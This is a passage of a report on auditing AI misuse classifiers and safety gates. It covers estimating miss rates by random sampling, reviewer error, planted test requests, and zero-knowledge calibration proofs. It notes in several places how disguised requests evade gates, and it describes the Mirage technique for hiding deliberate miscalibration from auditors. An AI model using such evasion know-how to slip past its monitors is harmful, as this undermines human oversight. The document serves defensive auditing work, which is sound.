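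Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model, with safeguards in Fable and without them in Mythos. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations can apply for Mythos through verification programs, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

### The pause on new releases

Three weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Amodei explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

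Johnson's report does not clearly distinguish the pause from a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way for safety measures to keep pace with development. The pause has no fixed length and depends on progress with the classifiers.

The pause goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes it fairly good evidence that the company sees a real weakness. The classifiers haven't necessarily got worse, though. If a new model made each successful misuse ten times as harmful, the classifiers would have to miss a tenth as many harmful requests to keep the expected harm the same. Anthropic could try to achieve this with a still larger safety margin, as it did in June, but more harmless users would then get the weaker model's answer, which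 would be a greater loss if the new model were much better than the fallback.

In his explanation, Amodei gives no miss rate and doesn't say which classifiers fell short. Outsiders can't tell from it how much improvement Anthropic requires before it resumes releases, or how close Fable 5.2's safeguards are to the minimum Anthropic considers acceptable.

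## How escalation decisions could be audited

An operator has to measure its gate's miss rate on real traffic before it can publish one. But it usually learns whether a request was harmful only if the gate escalated it, because nobody reviews the rest. Any gate judged on those records alone would appear to catch every harmful request.

In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. Doctors mostly do biopsies on patients with abnormal screening results, so they rarely discover the cancers that screening missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients.

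| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, imaging seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The classic correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that patients without biopsies have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same imaging result. Under that assumption, imaging catches only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57% (last column). *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests, which would suit a cascade where several checks together determine which cases a person sees.

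The correction fails if doctors chose the 40 patients with normal images because of worrying symptoms. Operators have the same problem because the unescalated requests they notice tend to come from complaints or known attacks. Choosing which requests to review at random avoids this bias.

### Sampling the requests that nobody checked

An operator could estimate the gate's misses in five steps:

1. List every request that the servers answered, and remove those the gate escalated.
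2. Choose requests from the list at random, and record each one's chance of selection.
3. Have reviewers who can't see the gate's scores decide whether each request was harmful.
4. Count each harmful request as 1 divided by its chance of selection, so that one chosen with a 1% chance counts as 100.
5. Add these up to estimate the number of misses, then divide by the total number of harmful requests, escalated or not, to get the miss rate.

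The list of conversations to audit has to come from the servers because the classifier records only the traffic it ran on. A sample from its logs would have missed all the contractor chats for which Anthropic's biology filters were switched off.

In the first section's worked example, the gate escalates 95 of 100 harmful requests and leaves 949,910 requests unescalated, five of them harmful. Suppose reviewers read a random 1% of the unescalated requests, about 9,500. There is a 95% chance that they find nothing harmful and estimate zero misses. If they find one harmful request, they estimate 100 misses. The estimates average five over many audits, but no single audit's estimate is close to five.

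If reviewers find no harmful requests in a random sample, the result still puts an upper limit on the share that is harmful. If that share is p, the chance that n random requests are all harmless is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The upper end of the 95% confidence range for p is therefore about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. With 9,500 reviews, the limit is about 1 in 3,200, so the gate could have missed as many as 300 harmful requests and its recall could be as low as 24%.

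To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unescalated requests are harmful, reviewers must check about 300,000 of them and find none that are harmful. At two minutes each, that takes 10,000 hours. In the worked example, this result would show that the gate misses at most nine harmful requests and has a recall of at least 91%. Even 300,000 reviews may not be enough. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, the reviewers have a 78% chance of finding at least one harmful request. If they find exactly one, the operator needs about 474,000 reviews in total to show the same limit.

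Estimates based on a few misses are also unstable. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding two cancers among the 40 patients with normal images gives a corrected recall of 77%, and finding one gives 87%. They also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

Some companies already sample what their checks let through. Meta's *Prevalence* explains how the company estimates the share of views on Facebook and Instagram that show content violating its rules. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, because its samples contain too few examples for a more precise estimate.

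### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

An operator can do fewer reviews by drawing a larger share of them from requests that the gate almost escalated. Suppose the threshold is 0.02, the unescalated requests fall into two bands, and the operator has capacity for 20,000 reviews.

| Gate's score | Requests | Harmful requests | Reviews, equal chances | Reviews, weighted towards the threshold |
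|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | 50,000 | 8 | 1,050 | 15,000 |
| Below 0.005 | 900,000 | 2 | 18,950 | 5,000 |

If every request has an equal chance of being reviewed, reviewers find 0.2 harmful requests on average. With the weighted sample they find 2.4, and finding that many with equal chances would take about 230,000 reviews. To keep the estimate unbiased, each harmful request found in the upper band counts as 3.3 requests, and each one found in the lower band counts as 180.

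The weighted sample is worse at finding the gate's confident errors. If a new disguise gives 100 harmful requests scores below 0.005, the weighted sample has a 43% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 88% for the sample with equal chances. Even if 5,000 sampled requests from the lower band all turn out to be harmless, that band could still contain 540 misses. Attackers try to get such low scores, so an operator should select a large part of the sample independently of the gate's scores.

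*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses every day to draw weighted samples of posts, favouring widely seen posts with high risk scores. The system adds a small constant to each score so that every post has some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for posts that reviewers could never see. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

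Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made each post's chance of selection proportional to a power of its risk score. Using the score itself made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Using the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because each violation found among low-scoring posts then counted as a very large number of violations. When they made the scores less informative, the estimates stayed accurate on average but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

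Dividing traffic into groups before sampling gives some protection against bad scores. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that samples every group in proportion to its size and favours suspicious cases within each. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring suspicious cases without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling. The combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling on that dataset, and about nine times as efficient on images of handwritten digits. On another set of digits, however, grouping made the estimate less efficient. The classifiers in these tests were wrong on 0.4% to 19% of cases, so the gains may not carry over to errors as rare as one in 100,000.

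### When reviewers are wrong or disagree

As in the earlier calibration example, mistaken labels can outnumber the real misses: one per thousand means about 300 false discoveries in 300,000 reviews. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless items that reviewers wrongly mark as harmful, and r is the share of harmful items they recognize. If the measured share is 0.2%, f is 0.1% and r is 90%, the true share is 0.11%. But if f is 0.15%, the true share is only 0.06%. An operator looking for one harmful request in 100,000 can't measure f precisely enough for this correction to work. A more practical method is to have a second group of reviewers reread everything the first group marked as harmful, since that is only a few hundred requests.

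Rereading doesn't recover the harmful requests that the first reviewers overlooked, but the operator can measure how often reviewers miss such requests by mixing ones already known to be harmful into their work.

A language model could do most of the reviewing in an audit. Pinterest uses one to label more than a million items a day at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and people check a random sample of its labels. But a model auditing a safety gate may be fooled by the same disguised requests as the gate, and the audit would then undercount the gate's misses. The reviewing model should therefore differ from the gate as much as possible and read the whole conversation, including the answer.

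*Beyond Simulations* (2026) used a language model to judge 20,000 real sessions with a mental health chatbot. Clinicians then reviewed sessions that the model had flagged but the chatbot's safety classifier had not, and confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The chatbot had still responded appropriately in most of these, and the study counts only three as failures of the whole system. An audit should report the classifier's misses as well as the failures of the whole system, because the misses show how much depends on the model that answers users, which the operator may later replace.

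Experts also disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judging whether a response was desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. That can be weaker agreement than it sounds, because two people who each approved 85% of responses at random would agree about 75% of the time.

When a harm is rare, disagreements among reviewers can greatly change an audit's result. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, and it warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures like this. An audit could give one estimate that counts only the misses all reviewers agree on and another that counts every request any reviewer considered harmful. If the two are far apart, the operator needs a clearer policy more than a larger sample. Reviewers could also record whether each disagreement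 comes from missing evidence or an unclear rule, the distinction Bachar and colleagues draw.

*GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, attributes a substantial share of the model's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. That may well be right, but developers who recheck only the cases scored as errors will find the wrong labels that lowered their model's score and miss those that raised it. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the cases scored as correct, without knowing how any case was scored.

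### Planted requests

Operators can also test the gate with requests whose correct treatment they already know. If testers send 500 harmful requests through ordinary-looking accounts and the gate misses 10, its miss rate on such requests is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.6%. Estimating the rate this precisely from random traffic would take millions of reviews.

Planted requests test the whole system as users encounter it, including whether the gate is running. A few sent through Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have revealed within days that the filters there were off. Planted requests also show what share of harmful cases human reviewers catch, which their overall accuracy doesn't measure.

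This method tests only the kinds of request that testers have thought of. A gate could catch all 500 planted requests and still miss requests disguised in a way that nobody at the company knows about. The results may also mislead if the gate uses account history and the test accounts have none. Operators should keep planted requests out of the training data, replace them regularly, and include harmless ones that look suspicious, so that a gate can't score well by flagging everything.

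### Breakdowns, replays and logs

A gate can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for some users. Suppose 10,000 requests score about 0.02 and 200 of them are harmful, as the scores imply. If 9,000 are in English and 150 of those are harmful, the rate in English is 1.7%. The other 1,000 are in Swahili and include 50 harmful requests, a rate of 5%. The gate underestimates the risk in Swahili by more than half, but only a separate calibration curve for each language would show this.

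Auditors can break down the same sample by language, topic, country and type of account, as Pinterest does, but small groups get few reviews. A language with 1% of the traffic gets about 3,000 of 300,000 reviews, enough to show only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its unescalated requests are harmful. Operators often don't know users' age, ethnicity or religion, and collecting this information for the audit would create a new risk.

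*Clio* (2024) used a breakdown by topic to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample of Claude conversations was, grouped the conversations by topic, and compared the ratings with how often the classifiers flagged each group. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. These are useful leads, but Anthropic treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison can't find errors that the model and the classifiers share. *Clio* also acknowledges that grouping can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse.

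When an operator changes the threshold or the classifier, it can replay stored traffic through the new version and review only the requests that the two versions treat differently. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.03 would stop the gate from escalating 10,000 old requests. The second stage has already judged all of them, so the operator can see how many it blocked. But a replay can't show how users would have reacted to the new version. Some would have reworded a newly blocked request, and others would have continued a conversation that the old version ended.

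**Logs and appeals.** For every flagged request, the log should record the version of the gate, the score, the second stage's verdict, what the user received, whether the system told them about the safeguard, and any appeal and its outcome. Appeals are a poor measure of false alarms. If the system wrongly blocks 500 people, 20 appeal and the operator grants 15 of the appeals, the operator will count 15 false alarms instead of 500. Users don't appeal safeguards that are hidden from them. The operator therefore needs to review a random sample of flagged requests as well as one of unflagged requests.

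### The cost to privacy

Reviewing unescalated requests requires someone to read conversations that the gate classified as harmless, and almost all of them are. Meta excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram from its measurements, but the same exclusion would leave a chatbot developer with almost nothing to measure, because nearly all chatbot conversations are private.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, the results can be traced to individual accounts, so only a small group of authorized staff can see them. Clio excludes the accounts of some trusted organizations with agreements that Anthropic won't retain their data. These agreements protect legitimate secrets, but auditors can't sample that traffic later, so an audit should at least state what share of all traffic it makes up.

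Operators can limit the intrusion on users' privacy by removing names, having a model read most of the sample, and deleting the text once the reviewers have finished. But removing identifying details may also remove evidence of intent, and deleting the text early makes replays impossible.

### Proving that uncertainty is real

An outside auditor has to consider that the operator might be dishonest as well as mistaken. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be uncertain about them, then sends them into a long review that many will abandon.

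A demonstration called Mirage trains a model normally on most people. For a targeted group, it rewards the model for spreading its probabilities almost evenly across the possible answers, with a small preference for the correct one. In one test, the targets were people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted home improvement loans. Mirage pushed the model's confidence in its verdicts on them towards 60%, though the model was still right about 94% of the time. The model's overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

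Checking calibration reveals the deception, because verdicts given with 60% confidence are right much more than 60% of the time. In the loan test, the average calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points in the confidence range that Mirage targeted.

Confidential Guardian lets an auditor check a model's calibration without seeing the model. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to a model, so it cannot substitute another later. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers, and the lender proves that the committed model produced each prediction. The lender then sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and proves whether the calibration error in every bin is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns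 only whether the model passed.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per test case for the loan model, so 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. Rabanser and colleagues reported 333 seconds per case for a model that estimates age from photographs, which comes to more than five weeks for 10,000 cases. Guard models with billions of parameters are far larger than either, so the method isn't yet practical for them.

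The test cases must also include people from the group the operator is targeting. Mirage became much harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that group from the test data. A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty, since many models are badly calibrated by accident.

A safety gate would need a different version of the test. Suppose an operator wants to send a competitor's researchers to a weaker model, so it raises the risk scores of their harmless requests from 0.001 to 0.03, just above a threshold of 0.02. The gate's confidence that the requests are harmless falls only from 99.9% to 97%. Confidential Guardian uses bins of equal width, and with ten bins both figures fall in the top one. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is at most about three percentage points, so an auditor who tolerates five would pass the gate. Detecting the manipulation would take much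 narrower bins around the threshold and many test requests from the affected group.

### Government testing and legal duties

Government institutes have mostly tested how hard safeguards are to break. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to give designated US government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test both before release. It also promised to share new safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks. These promises are voluntary, though Anthropic says such rules should become law and apply equally to all leading developers. They would improve the evidence about determined attackers, but they don't include measuring how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use.

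The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Lawmakers wrote this requirement mainly for services that carry users' content, such as social networks, so it is poorly suited to chatbots that screen requests. A company could also arguably comply by reporting how many of its removals it later reversed, which doesn't measure how often the system missed something it should have caught. A more useful rule would require companies to check a random sample of what the system let through.

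An outside auditor wouldn't have to read the whole sample. The auditor could choose the requests at random, so that the operator couldn't pick easy ones, and let the operator's staff label them. The auditor could then recheck a few hundred of the labels on the operator's premises.

### What an audit report should contain

- **Coverage:** the products, platforms and accounts that the gate checks, the share of traffic it doesn't check, and the reasons.
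- **Versions:** the gate, second stage, fallback models and thresholds in use, with the date of every change.
- **Misses:** the number of unescalated requests reviewed in each score band, their chances of selection, the harmful ones found, and the estimated total with a 95% range. If reviewers found none, the report should give the upper limit instead of zero.
- **False alarms:** the share of harmless requests that the system delayed, blocked or sent to a weaker model, estimated from a random sample of flagged requests.
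- **Results for the whole system:** the harm that remains after the second stage, the fallback and the answering model have all acted. Bhatti and Vaddina likewise recommend scoring harm and not only whether a model noticed an attack.
- **A fair comparison:** the same figures for the previous version and for a simple alternative, such as sending everything to the second stage, chosen before anyone sees the results.
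- **Breakdowns:** results by type of harm, language, topic and kind of account, with the number of reviews behind each figure.
- **Planted tests:** who wrote the requests, how many the gate and the human reviewers caught, and whether the developers had seen similar ones.
- **Labels:** who the reviewers were, how often they disagreed, and the results under strict and lenient readings of the policy.
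- **Users:** the number of appeals, their outcomes, the time they took, and any safeguard that acts without telling the user.
- **Independence:** who chose the sample, what the outside auditors could examine, and what the operator withheld from them.
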